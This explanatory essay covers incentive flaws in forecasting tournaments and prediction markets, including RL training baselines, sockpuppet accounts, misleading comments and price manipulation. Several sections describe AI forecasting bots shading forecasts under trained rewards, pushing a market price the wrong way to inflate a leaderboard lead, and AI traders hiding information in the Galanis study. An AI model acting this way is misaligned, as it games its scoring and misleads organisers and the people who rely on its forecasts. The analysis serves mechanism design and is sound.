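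The rule that Metaculus used before March 2024 had a worse version of this flaw. It paid each forecaster in proportion to the exponential of her summed log scores, multiplied by a measure of participation. The exponential undoes the logarithm, so each question contributes a factor equal to her probability for the actual outcome divided by the median's. The expected value of that factor is linear in her report, as with the naive score. If she believes 70%, the median is 60%, and her share of the pool is small, an honest report multiplies her expected prize by 1.04 and a report of 100% multiplies it by 1.17. Adding questions doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. Metaculus based the rule on Kelly betting, which makes honesty optimal for someone who wants the highest expected *logarithm* of her winnings, but few people think about a $1,000 prize pool that way.

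Prizes for rank are the most familiar case. Metaculus offered fixed prizes to the top five in a 2024 contest with the blogger Scott Alexander, and notes on the contest page that its usual prizes, unlike these, "align with proper scoring rules". In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues give a two-person example. One forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and expects her rival to report 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. Reporting 95% instead raises her chance of winning to 80%, by her own estimate, because she then wins if the event happens.

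They also cite the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, run by the data-science site Kaggle. He said he had modelled what his competitors were likely to submit and then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Having many questions does not always solve this. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) examined contests won by the highest total score. It identified some conditions under which forecasters report roughly what they believe, and others under which they misreport in equilibrium however many questions there are.

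### Drawing lots for the prize

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule that picks a winner without chance can make honest reporting strictly better than any alternative. They propose a lottery in which a forecaster's probability of winning is a proper score. With n forecasters, each starts with a probability of 1/n. The organiser then adds 1/n times the difference between that forecaster's score and the average of the others' scores, where scores run from 0 to 1.

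If three people forecast 80%, 60% and 50% and the event happens, their scores under one minus the squared error are 0.96, 0.84 and 0.75. Their chances of winning the prize are 38.8%, 32.8% and 28.3%. Each forecaster's chance depends on her own proper score minus something she can't affect, so she should forecast honestly if she wants the highest chance of winning. Unlike most results about scoring, this one doesn't require her to be indifferent to risk.

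However, luck largely decides the winner. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so in a tournament with 173 bots, as in Metaculus' spring contest, even a perfect forecaster competing against very inaccurate ones would win only about 1% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues' second mechanism holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of questions grows.

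That could take a very long tournament. With 173 bots and 500 questions, an average bot would win 2.9 lotteries, and a bot whose score was 0.05 better than the others' on every question would win 3.0. The forecasters must also believe that the questions are unrelated, and questions about the same election or war rarely are. These mechanisms suit small contests, or contests whose organiser cares more about honest forecasts than about finding the best forecaster.

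### Baselines in reinforcement learning

A developer who trains a model by trial and error also subtracts a baseline, and whether the baseline does any harm depends on a similar condition. In the basic method, REINFORCE, the trainer samples an answer from the model and adjusts the model to make that answer more likely, in proportion to its reward minus the baseline. The expected policy gradient is the average adjustment over all the answers the model might have given.

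If the baseline b is the same whichever answer the trainer samples, it does not change the average gradient. Where π(a) is the probability that the model gives answer a, the baseline contributes the sum of π(a) × b × ∇log π(a) over all answers, which equals b times the gradient of the sum of the π(a). That sum is always one, so its gradient is zero. Subtracting a baseline close to the average reward makes training less noisy without changing the average gradient.

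A baseline that depends on the sampled answer can change which answer training favours. Suppose the model in the bill example sometimes answers 70% and sometimes 68%, and the evidence supports 70%. If each answer is scored against the average of the other nine forecasts, the expected rewards are 0.0400 for 70% and 0.0396 for 68%, so training favours 70%. If each answer is also included in the average it is scored against, the expected rewards are 0.0324 and 0.0327, so training favours 68%.

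A baseline that depends on the scored forecaster can also be useful. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a scheme in which a model picks an option at random according to its own probabilities. Its reward is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it gave that option. The subtraction makes the average adjustment follow the Brier score, whereas training without it would push the model towards certainty in the likelier option. When the evidence supports 70% for one option and the model gives it 70%, both options have an expected reward of zero, so training stops pushing the model towards either one.

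#### Group averages and leave-one-out averages

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, subtracts the average reward of a whole group of answers from each answer's reward. An alternative, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), subtracts the average of the other answers only. If four answers have rewards of −0.04, −0.09, −0.16 and −0.25, the best answer is 0.095 above the group average and 0.127 above the average of the other three.

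For every answer in the group, the first margin is exactly three quarters of the second. With K answers, the ratio is (K − 1)/K, so the two methods push the model in the same direction by different amounts. *Le Critique* (2026) concludes that the bias in GRPO's average is "luckily not too problematic". A slightly higher learning rate makes up for the difference.

GRPO's original version also divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which is the step that can pull forecasts away from the evidence. Leaving the answer out of the average doesn't fix this. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) shows that dividing RLOO's margins by their own spread gives exactly the GRPO formula. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division and, as *ViRA* (2026) notes, differs from RLOO only by the constant factor.

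When a trainer rewards a model with its score minus the market's, and compares each sampled answer with the average of its group, the market's score cancels if the price is the same for every answer in the group. The model then receives the same updates as if the reward were its own score alone. A crowd forecast that already includes the model's submitted forecast also cancels, as long as all the sampled answers share it. The incentive to shade the forecast remains only if each answer has its own baseline, for example because the trainer simulates a crowd that includes that answer, or submits each answer to a live platform and waits for the result.

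A leave-one-out baseline can create a new distortion if a developer builds it into the reward and then applies a group method as well. Suppose a model gives eight answers and the trainer rewards each one for beating the average forecast of the other seven. The trainer then subtracts the average reward of the rest of the group, as RLOO does. An answer that improves the other answers' baselines lowers their rewards, which widens its own margin over them. If the evidence supports 80% and the other seven answers are 50%, the training most favors an answer of about 84%, so the model learns to exaggerate to correct the others.

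*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) analyses the general case of this hidden dependence. Its remedy is to recalculate the other answers' rewards as if the answer being scored were not in the group, before subtracting them.

### The rewards that forecasting models train on

Published forecasting models mostly avoid these problems because their developers reward them for matching the outcome. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the negative Brier score. Ye and colleagues used the same score in AlphaBet, plus a small reward for correct formatting, and tried the log score in a side experiment. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) added a point for a correct answer on questions that ask for a name or a phrase, because the Brier score alone gave the model little reason to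 guess when its confidence was low. It used only the Brier score for the 2,000 yes-or-no Metaculus questions in its training set and ignored the crowd's forecasts.

*FutureWorld* (2026) comes closest to a setting where influence would be possible. Its model answers questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet and is rewarded when they resolve. The reward is again the negative Brier score, which does not involve a crowd or market.

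*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model rewarded on outcomes can drift towards forecasts near 0% and 100% after enough passes over the training questions. This can happen even though the Brier score is proper, because a model that has memorised the answers to a fixed set of questions gets its best training score by being certain. The survey by Xu et al. raises a related concern that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise whatever happened.

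None of these experiments trains a model against a baseline that the model's forecasts can move, whether a crowd average, a market price or a trading profit. They therefore don't test the prediction, derived from the formulas, that a trained model would learn to shade its forecasts.

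## Moving the baseline through other forecasters and extra accounts

Under a leave-one-out baseline, the bot can still change what the other nine forecasters report, and its owner can register another account that counts as one of the "others". The example numbers below are calculated from the scoring rules, not measured on a live platform.

### Forecasts that others copy

Suppose the others can see the bot's forecast, and each of them moves a fraction h of the way towards it. Under the Brier score, the best report then follows the earlier shading formula, with h in place of the bot's own weight w and c as the others' average before they copy:

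p* = q + h(c − q)/(1 + h)

In a large crowd w is tiny, but h can still be large, because hundreds of people can follow one respected forecaster. Suppose the others start at 50% and move three tenths of the way towards whatever the bot reports. A bot that believes 70% then scores best by reporting 65.4%.

The Peer score has the same problem. If all nine start at 50%, the bot's best report is about 65.8%. Averaging the others' scores keeps honest reporting the bot's best strategy only if some of them copy the bot exactly and the rest ignore it. The average then includes a share of the bot's own score, which only shrinks the bot's lead.

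Shading recovers little of the reward the bot loses when others copy it. In this example, the bot's expected reward under the Brier score is 0.0400 without copying. With copying, it is 0.0196 if the bot is honest and 0.0215 if it shades. If the bot could hide its forecast, it would gain about ten times as much as it does by shading. Whether it can also gain by waiting depends on the scoring. If the organiser averages scores over ten days and others copy from the second day, an honest forecast made on the first day earns an average of 0.0216 a day, while one made on the last day earns 0.0040. If only the forecast standing at a set moment counts, the bot loses nothing by waiting until just before that moment.

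Forecasters can also copy each other through the published crowd forecast. Suppose the nine people each move halfway towards the average of all ten forecasts. The bot makes up a tenth of that average, so h is 0.05 after one move. If they do this ten times while the bot's forecast stays the same, h reaches 0.40 and the best report falls to 64.3%. This is close to a worst case, since real people also have their own views, which limit how far they move.

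Forecasters can score well by copying the crowd. According to Metaculus, its Community Prediction would have finished second in a bot tournament in late 2024. A top-50 forecaster on the site, who co-wrote the tournament simulation, thought that copying the median could have taken a new user into the top 100 within months under the old points system. Sempere and Lawsen add that people who copy the crowd on many questions seldom return to update their forecasts, so an early forecast can keep its influence after the news has changed.

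When a reader raised this problem, Metaculus replied that hiding the crowd forecast at the start of a question helps "somewhat" and that it was monitoring users' behaviour. It was also considering accuracy measures that leave out forecasts at or near the Community Prediction. It went further in its first bot tournament, where it hid the Community Prediction for the full 24 hours that each question was open, although bots could use any public forecasts they found elsewhere. In later tournaments, it hid the Pro forecasters' answers from the bots for the same reason.

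### Throwaway accounts

The bot's owner could instead register an eleventh account and have it report 1% on the bill. The average of the "others" drops from 50% to 45.1%, and the bot's expected reward for honestly reporting 70% rises from 0.0400 to 0.0620. Honest reporting still gives the bot its highest expected reward, but its score now overstates its skill.

The Peer score can be manipulated in the same way. Suppose everyone in a contest believes that an event has an 80% chance, reports it, and so expects a score of zero. If an extra account reports 1%, its expected log score is 0.8 × ln 0.01 + 0.2 × ln 0.99, or −3.69, compared with −0.50 for an honest report. This difference of 3.19 lowers the average that everyone else has to beat.

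| Accounts answering the question, including the throwaway | Gain for each other account if the event happens | Gain if it does not | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +438 | −160 | +319 |
| 11 | +43.8 | −16.0 | +31.9 |
| 50 | +8.9 | −3.3 | +6.5 |
| 173 | +2.5 | −0.9 | +1.9 |

Rivals who answered that question gain exactly as much as the owner does, so the attack doesn't move her past any of them. She gains only on rivals who skipped the question, because they score zero on it regardless of the throwaway account. Sempere and Lawsen describe this attack with many puppet accounts, and point out that it benefits the owner when she answers questions that few others do. The first row of the table is the extreme case, where only the owner and her throwaway account answer.

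Even in a large tournament, the effect can change a close ranking. In Metaculus's spring 2026 results, the fifth-placed bot finished 69 points ahead of the sixth. The fifth answered 228 questions and the sixth 289, based on dividing each bot's total score by its average. If every question had been like the one in the table, a single throwaway account answering all of them would have raised the sixth bot's total by about 112 points more than the fifth's, enough to swap their places. The top two bots answered 288 and 290 questions, so the same account would have changed the 149-point gap between them by only about 4 points.

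If each point won or lost were worth a cent, the attack would lose money. With 11 accounts on the question, the throwaway would lose $3.19, the owner's main account would gain 32 cents, and the other nine accounts would gain the rest. But Metaculus doesn't charge an account for a negative total, so the owner keeps her main account's gain without having to cover the throwaway's losses.

Metaculus bases prizes on squared totals, so raising everyone's total by the same amount can also help a weaker forecaster. In the $1,000 example with totals of 1,200, 600 and 300, adding 300 points to each total would raise the third forecaster's prize from $48 to $105 and cut the winner's from $762 to $658. In a contest with 11 forecasters, adding 300 points to each total would take nine or ten questions like the one in the table.

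An owner can make more money from an extra account that forecasts well. If a bot is due 5% of a large tournament's prize pool, a second account that submits identical forecasts raises its owner's share to about 9.5%. Organisers therefore have a strong reason to limit entries even if nobody tries to drag the baseline down.

### Withholding evidence and misleading others

A forecaster can make other people's forecasts worse without a second account, by posting misleading comments. Suppose she has found evidence that puts the chance of an event at 80%, while everyone else reports 50%. If she says nothing, she expects a Peer score of +19.3. If she posts the evidence and everyone moves to 80%, she expects zero. If she posts something misleading that moves everyone to 30%, she expects +53.4. Her own best forecast is 80% in all three cases, so a proper score gives her no reason to misreport it,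 but she still has a strong incentive to mislead the others in her comments.

Sempere and Lawsen argue that this incentive already keeps people quiet. Most forecasts on GJ Open had no comment, and the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus commented on a median of 9% of the questions they answered, though one commented on 60%. A tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize pool attracted so few forecasts in its first round that the organisers began requiring at least three comments from each participant. One of the top ten forecasters said he was commenting less, especially in tournaments with prizes, because "it's better for me not to share".

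That statement is the most direct evidence that the incentive changes behaviour. The low comment rates are weaker evidence, because writing comments takes time and there is no comparison with a site where forecasters don't compete. Sempere and Lawsen also worry about a selection effect. If some people share information and others only read it, the readers will rise in the rankings over time, even if nobody sets out to exploit anyone.

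They also give reasons why deception is harder than silence. Other forecasters can point out flaws in a weak argument, and GJ Open shows everyone the forecast beside the comment, so they can see when someone argues for 30% but forecasts 80%. Even without a comment, a forecast of 100% from someone with a good record reveals that she knows something.

Their real examples of false information come from PredictIt, a US political betting site. In 2017 an unknown outfit, Delphi Analytica, released a poll of Michigan's 2018 Senate race that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow, 30% to 26%. The price of a contract paying $1 if Stabenow won re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 the next day, and ended the day at 70. Anyone who had sold at 78 cents and bought back at 63 would have made 15 cents a share. A forecaster scored against the price would also have benefited,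 without trading. If the forecaster believed 78% throughout, their expected Brier lead over the price would have gone from zero to 0.0225 when the price reached 63 cents.

Michael McDonald, a political scientist who investigated the poll, thought its makers mainly wanted to troll the press and that moving the market was secondary. Delphi Analytica denied trying to move the market. A second outfit, CSP Polling, claimed to have polled several special elections that year and kept publishing after journalists exposed it as fake. These cases show that false information can move a price that someone might use as a baseline, though not that anyone spread it to improve a forecasting score.

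Sempere and Lawsen suggest several remedies, such as paying a group of forecasters for their joint accuracy, or separating the people who gather evidence from those who forecast. They also propose a collaborative score that adds the crowd's accuracy to the forecaster's own. If a forecaster can persuade the others by sharing her evidence, she does best under this rule by sharing it and forecasting honestly. If she can't persuade them, the rule can reward exaggeration. Suppose the two parts of the score count equally and the crowd forecast is a plain average that includes her. In the case of the bill, a forecaster who believes 70% would do best by reporting 71.8%, because exaggerating pulls the crowd forecast closer to her belief. Sempere and Lawsen also note that the organiser has to pay the score out directly, and so can't fix the size of the prize pool in advance.

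Bot tournaments have a simpler way to get competitors to share their reasoning. Metaculus has counted a bot's forecast only if the bot posted its reasoning, but in the 2024 tournament it kept those comments private until the question closed. By then, other forecasters could no longer use the evidence or be misled by a false argument.

### Bots that share a model and a news feed

Many accounts' forecasts can move together without anyone planning it. Metaculus ran 62 of the 173 bots in the spring 2026 tournament, up from four in the last quarter of 2024. Its bots used different language models but the same prompt, and its top 12 all got their news from one service, AskNews. Outside bots also had similarities. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the ten best performers among the bot makers who answered its survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine of them used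 GPT-5.4.

Metaculus' support helps students and hobbyists to enter, but it also steers entrants towards the same few inputs. For the summer tournament, Metaculus (2026) offered a template bot, free model credits from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and searches through AskNews. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that prize-winning bots used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with one for the others.

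Suppose the shared news service misses a story that raises the chance of an event from 50% to 80%. If 62 bots relying on it report 50% and the other 111 report 80%, the expected Peer score is +6.9 for each of the 111 and −12.4 for each of the 62. This accidental error gives the better-informed bots several times the advantage that a single throwaway account would. A fake poll that got into the service would have the same effect.

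A median protects less against a group of forecasters than against a single one. If 62 of 173 bots all forecast lower than the rest, the median falls from the middle of the other 111 forecasts to the 25th lowest of them. One model update or one change to a shared prompt could therefore move a crowd forecast a long way, even though each account has almost no influence on its own.

Running a group of accounts can also train a model to misreport its forecast. Suppose a developer runs 62 identical accounts in a crowd of 173 and trains their shared model to beat the other accounts' average forecast. Leaving each account out of its own baseline removes only one of the 62 copies. If the evidence supports 80% and the other 111 bots report 50%, the accounts do best by all reporting about 72%. Under the Peer score, the copies' scores cancel, so each account keeps about 65% of its lead over the unrelated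 bots and still does best by reporting 80%.

No real group of bots is as uniform as this. Metaculus' bots run on models from several companies, and those models can disagree. Jan Flatley-Feldman, whose bot finished 11th in the spring, included Grok in his ensemble because its errors correlated weakly with those of the other models. This suggests that he found the other models' errors noticeably alike. But the published rankings compare total scores, and two bots can have similar totals while making different mistakes. Measuring how similar the bots' forecasts are would require comparing them question by question.

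Human forecasters may add to the overlap by consulting the same AI tools. Metaculus (2025) lets human entrants use AI tools under its general competition rules, as long as the final forecasts reflect their own decisions. If ten people each ask the same chatbot for a starting estimate, they count as ten forecasters, but their errors may be closely related.

### Account rules and detection

The same rules allow only one entry per contest. Anyone who enters more than once by using several email addresses, identities or devices loses all their entries, and Metaculus can remove anyone it believes has cheated. Bots can't win prizes unless a contest's own rules allow it. Contests with outside sponsors have similar limits. Metaculus' *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament* repeat the ban on extra entries. For a 2025 student contest sponsored by RAND, Metaculus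 allowed one account per person and checked prize eligibility by hand.

Metaculus' rules for bot tournaments have become looser in one respect. In 2024, they allowed "only 1 bot per person or team". The *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* page allows "one prize-eligible bot per user", which stops a developer from collecting two prizes but doesn't clearly forbid a second, ineligible bot. That second bot could still affect other participants' Peer scores, since forecasts from Metaculus' own bots count towards those scores even though the bots are ineligible for prizes.

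Many of the checks also apply only to people who want a prize. Winners have to verify their identity and complete a survey about their bot, and bot makers must let Metaculus inspect their code. The owner of a throwaway account never has to claim a prize, so she can avoid the identity check. Email addresses are also a weak barrier, since the 2024 instructions explained how to open a bot account by adding a plus sign and extra text to an existing Google address.

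The forecasts themselves would probably be a better way to find throwaway accounts. An account that reports 1% whenever everyone else reports 80% is easy to notice, especially if it answers the same unusual questions as one other account. An attacker can make it look like an ordinary weak forecaster, for example by reporting 60% instead of 1%, but then the expected gain for each other account in a contest of 11 falls from 31.9 points to 0.9. Forecasting on many questions also takes some effort because a bot has to post its reasoning with each forecast, though a language model can write that reasoning easily.

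So the arithmetic supports the view that throwaway accounts are a poor way to cheat in a large tournament that most entrants complete. There is less evidence that such attacks are rare. Sempere and Lawsen present the puppet-account attack as a hypothetical, and in 2021 they judged that misleading information was not yet an urgent problem. They attributed this to forecasting being a small field, and noted that the Metaculus and GJ Open communities frown on people who pursue accuracy at others' expense. They expected the problem to grow if prizes rose and the community became less close-knit. Metaculus says it monitors copying but doesn't say how many accounts it has checked or removed. The number of suspicious accounts, and how much each one changed the leaderboard, would be much better evidence than a lack of complaints.

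## Market prices as a baseline for an AI that trades

A bot that trades on a prediction market can move its own baseline even if nobody copies it, because its orders change the price. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if an event happens. A bot estimates an 80% chance of the event, so it buys contracts until the price reaches 80 cents. Whether the bot seems to have beaten the market depends on which price the organiser compares it with. The worked examples below are derived from the rules of scoring and trading, not from data on real traders.

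### Prices before, after and around a trade

If the organiser uses the price just before the trade, the baseline is 50% and the bot's forecast of 80% has an expected Brier lead of 0.09. If the organiser uses the closing price and nobody else trades, the baseline is 80% and the bot's lead is zero, even if its forecast was well informed. If the organiser uses the average price over the day and the bot trades at noon, the baseline is 65% and the expected lead is 0.0225.

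The average also rewards shading if the organiser treats the price at which the bot stops buying as its forecast. A noon trade has an own weight of one half, so the best stopping point under the shading formula is 70 cents. The bot could avoid most of this penalty by trading just before the day ends, when its order has almost no weight in the average.

Only the price before the trade is free of the bot's influence, and only if the bot hasn't traded earlier. Suppose it sold contracts last week, and today's price is still 45 cents instead of 50 as a result. Its expected lead then rises from 0.09 to 0.1225. The same problem arises if a customer buys the bot's forecast and trades on it first. An organiser could use the price from before the bot's first trade, but that would give the bot credit for any news that has come out since. Benchmarks that record the price at a fixed moment also have this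 problem if the model has already traded.

Later prices are still a useful and demanding test of an early forecast because they reflect more news, but they are misleading if the forecaster has traded. If a bot buys at 50 cents and the price is 60 cents a week later, other traders may have come to agree with the bot, or the price may still reflect the bot's own order.

### Hanson's market scoring rule

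The economist Robin Hanson designed a market that uses the price before each trade as the baseline for that trade. Anyone can replace the current probability with a new one. Once the outcome is known, the trader receives the score of her new probability and pays the score of the one she replaced. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) says this market scoring rule acts as a simple scoring rule when few people trade and as an automated market maker when many do.

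The payment is a relative score. It is proper for a single trade because the trader can't change the price that stood before her trade. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) notes that each trader in effect pays the previous trader's score. The intermediate scores therefore cancel, and the sponsor pays only for the improvement from the opening price to the final one.

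In practice, traders buy and sell contracts instead of exchanging scores. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, explain one advantage of this, which is that a trader's payment for the contracts already covers the most she can lose. In the logarithmic version, a parameter b sets how many contracts it takes to move the price. To raise the price from r to p, a trader buys

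b × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(r/(1 − r))]

contracts and pays b × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) for them. If the event happens, her profit is b × ln(p/r), which is b times her log-score lead over the old price. If it doesn't happen, she loses what she paid.

With b at 100 and prices in dollars, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.80 means buying about 139 contracts for a total of $91.60. The table shows how much a trader who thinks the event is 80% likely would expect to make if they stopped buying at different prices.

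| Final price | Contracts bought | Cost | Profit if the event happens | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40.5 | $22.3 | $18.2 | $10.1 |
| 0.70 | 84.7 | $51.1 | $33.6 | $16.7 |
| 0.80 | 138.6 | $91.6 | $47.0 | $19.3 |
| 0.90 | 219.7 | $160.9 | $58.8 | $14.8 |

Her expected profit is highest when she moves the price to her belief, because each contract up to that point costs less than the 80 cents she thinks it is worth, and each one beyond it costs more. If b were 1,000, every number in the table except the prices would be ten times as large, and the sponsor's greatest possible loss would rise from $69 to $693.

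### Paper scores and real profits

A forecast's log-score lead over a market price also equals the growth rate of a Kelly bettor's money when she bets on that forecast at that price. A Kelly bettor maximises her expected log wealth. If she thinks an event has probability q, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens has a lower price m, she spends a fraction (q − m)/(1 − m) of her money on the contract. With a probability of 80% and a price of 50 cents, she spends 60%.

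Each dollar she started with becomes q/m dollars if the event happens and (1 − q)/(1 − m) dollars if it doesn't. In the example, her money is multiplied by 1.6 or 0.4. The logarithms of these multiples, ln q − ln m and ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − m), equal her log score minus the market's for each outcome. The market-relative log score in Forecast-Dojo therefore measures how fast a model's money would have grown if it had bet this way on one question after another.

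A lead over the market in Brier score is an imperfect guide to trading profit. A correct forecast of 54% against a market price of 50% gives the same expected Brier lead as a correct forecast of 1% against a price of 5%. But a Kelly bettor's expected growth rate is nearly eight times as high in the second case. The model that leads a benchmark scored with squared errors may therefore not be the one that would make the most money.

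The Kelly equivalence assumes that the bettor's orders don't move the price, and this matters more as she gets richer. Suppose her average log lead is 0.01 over 500 questions. If she can bet any amount at the quoted prices, one question at a time and without fees, her money grows about 148-fold. If her bets instead move each market's price to her belief, with b at 100, she earns an average of $1 per market, or $500 in total. A small account can grow as in the first case for a while, but once it is large, its profit is limited to about $1 per market.

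Paper profits ignore price impact in the same way. If the trader in the table could buy all 139 contracts at 50 cents, she would expect a profit of $41.60 instead of $19.30, so price impact reduces her expected profit by more than half. If she bought only four contracts, which would move the price by one cent, the reduction would be less than 2%.

The value of an unsold position can hide this cost. After the trader pushes the price to 80 cents, her 139 contracts are worth $110.90 at the market price, or $19.30 more than the $91.60 she paid. But selling them would push the price back down and return only what she paid. Someone who knew nothing about the event could produce the same apparent gain by making the same purchase, so results on settled contracts are better evidence of skill.

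A trader who dislikes risk will also stop before the price reaches her belief. With $100 in total and the same Kelly goal, the trader in the table would stop at about 66 cents, so an organiser who took that price as the trader's forecast would underestimate her confidence.

Most real-world prediction markets, as Wang and Pfeiffer note, match traders with each other instead of using a market maker like Hanson's. Price impact then depends on how many offers are waiting at each price. An informed trader can often reduce her price impact by buying gradually, so her earlier orders affect the price before each later one.

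### Bluffing in a market with repeated trades

A trader does best to trade honestly on her last trade, but an earlier trade can influence what others do before she trades again. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) defines bluffing as betting against one's own information to mislead later traders and profit from their mistakes.

Suppose a product has a 90% chance of launching on time if its two suppliers choose the same type of plug, and a 10% chance if they don't. Alice knows the first supplier's choice and Bob knows the second's. The suppliers choose independently. The first is equally likely to choose round or square plugs, and the second chooses round with 60% probability. Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again, in a logarithmic market with b = 100 that opens at 50 cents.

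If Alice learns that the first supplier chose round, she believes the probability is 58%. Moving the price to 58 cents earns her an expected $1.30. Bob can work out what she knows from this price, so he moves it to 90 or 10 cents, whichever is correct. Alice then has nothing to gain from her second trade.

If she instead moves the price to 42 cents, as she would if she had learned "square", she expects to lose $3.90 on the trade. Bob believes her and moves the price to 10 cents when it should be 90, or to 90 when it should be 10. Alice then corrects it for an expected profit of $175.80. Her expected net profit is $171.90, mostly at Bob's expense.

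Bob should learn not to trust her. But if he ignored her trades, she would lose nothing by trading honestly, and he would then have a reason to trust her again. Chen and colleagues prove that honest trading is not an equilibrium when traders' signals are independent of each other, as they are here. If trading can continue indefinitely, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of trades.

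The result reverses when the signals are independent *once the outcome is fixed*. In the paper's example, traders want to know whether a batch of products contains good or bad materials. Each has bought one product and knows whether it broke in the first month, which happens 1% of the time with good materials and 10% with bad. These observations overlap, because if one trader's product broke, the others' are more likely to have broken too. Honest trading is the only equilibrium here, and trading early is better than trading late, since whoever trades first gets paid for the information the traders have in common.

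This suggests that a bot reading the same news as everyone else has less reason to bluff than one with unusual evidence that is valuable only when combined with what others know. Real evidence doesn't always fit either case, though. Chen and colleagues also propose paying less for later trades. Traders can still bluff under this rule, but in any equilibrium the price approaches what it would be if everyone pooled their information.

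*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested language models in 1,772 markets that used Hanson's logarithmic rule. Three AI traders each received private clues and took turns trading. Some were told to maximise their profit over all remaining rounds and others to think only about the current one, but these instructions did not significantly affect the accuracy of the final price.

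The traders hid information. They could post public comments and write private notes to themselves, and in 99% of the markets their comments were on average shorter and less revealing than their notes. But they didn't seem to plan ahead. They became more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9 even when the market lasted nine rounds, so they gave away information while they still had trades to make. They were also no more open at their own last trade, when honesty would not have hurt them.

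The main analysis used small or older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, and none had been trained on trading profits. A model trained that way might learn to bluff. Galanis cites simulations by Dou and colleagues in which trading algorithms that used reinforcement learning colluded with each other.

### Rewards outside the market

A trader may also care about something other than trading profit. Suppose a developer's bot submits a forecast to an organiser and separately trades on the same question. The organiser pays a fixed amount for each unit by which the forecast's log score beats that of the market's closing price. The bot believes the probability is 80% and submits that as its forecast. The market price is 50 cents, with b = 100.

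| What the bot does | Expected trading profit | Expected log lead over the closing price | Total at $50 per unit | Total at $300 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys until the price is 80 cents | $19.3 | 0 | $19.3 | $19.3 |
| Doesn't trade | $0 | 0.193 | $9.6 | $57.8 |
| Sells until the price is 40 cents | −$14.2 | 0.335 | $2.5 | $86.2 |

The bot does best by trading honestly if it is paid $50 per unit of its lead, but at $300 a unit it does better by withholding its information from the market, and better still by pushing the price the wrong way. The threshold is $100, the value of b, because each extra unit of expected lead costs the bot b dollars in expected trading profit. Above the threshold, only the bot's budget limits how far it should push the price, as long as nobody else corrects the price before the market closes.

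The forecast is honest in every row, so checking it for shading would reveal nothing wrong. The organiser could remove the problem by using the price before the bot's first trade as the baseline. The bot's expected lead would then be 0.193 however it traded, and it could increase its total only by trading honestly.

The threshold also shows why thin markets make poor baselines when the prize is valuable. A leaderboard position that attracts customers or investors could easily be worth more than the cost of moving a small market. Political candidates have long had a similar motive, and have often bet on themselves to make their chances look better (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025, *How manipulable are prediction markets?*).

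### Experiments on price manipulation

Other traders can profit by correcting a manipulated price, so the effect of manipulation depends on how quickly and fully they do so. In 2006 Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published a laboratory experiment in which some traders had an extra incentive to push the price up. These traders made higher offers, but the others adjusted the prices at which they would trade, and market prices remained as accurate as before.

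*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) gives a theoretical reason why manipulation might make prices more accurate on average. If other traders don't know what price the manipulator wants, they can profit more from becoming informed, because they can trade against her.

In a less reassuring laboratory study, *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that manipulators with enough money could make a market's prices uninformative and mislead people who relied on them. Porter co-wrote both laboratory studies, so the different results probably reflect how much money and motivation the manipulators had rather than a disagreement between researchers.

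Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger experiment on Manifold, a site where users create most of the markets and trade in the site's own currency. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 yes-or-no markets to three groups. They raised the price by 5 percentage points in one group, lowered it by 5 points in another, and left the third alone. Because they chose the direction at random, their trades contained no information about the outcomes.

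The initial gap between the raised and lowered groups was about 10 points. If other traders had recognised the orders as uninformative and fully corrected for them, the gap would have disappeared.

| Time since the trades | Gap between the raised and lowered groups |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Over half of the effect was still there after 60 days. Among the 771 markets that hadn't resolved by then, the gap was 5.9 points.

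The markets were small, with an average of 27 traders. Users could donate their winnings to charity but couldn't convert them into cash. The experiment excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 units of the site's currency to move by 5 points, so no trade cost more than about $2. Prices recovered faster in markets with more trading. In those with above-median trading over the previous day, the gap fell to 4.9 points after a week, compared with 8.1 points in the others. Prices also seemed to recover faster when Metaculus had the same question, which gave traders another probability to check, but the evidence for this was weaker.

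Rasooly and Rozzi later repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. They moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap between the groups shrank over six days but didn't close. The markets could therefore be manipulated even when people traded for money, though the smaller sample makes it hard to tell whether they recovered faster.

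The effect may last because traders treat the price as evidence, so a random order changes what they believe. Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations show that a price can also stay distorted when nobody's beliefs change. With 11 risk-averse traders whose beliefs differed and stayed fixed, the price recovered only about 40% of the way, because the traders weren't willing to risk enough money to correct it fully.

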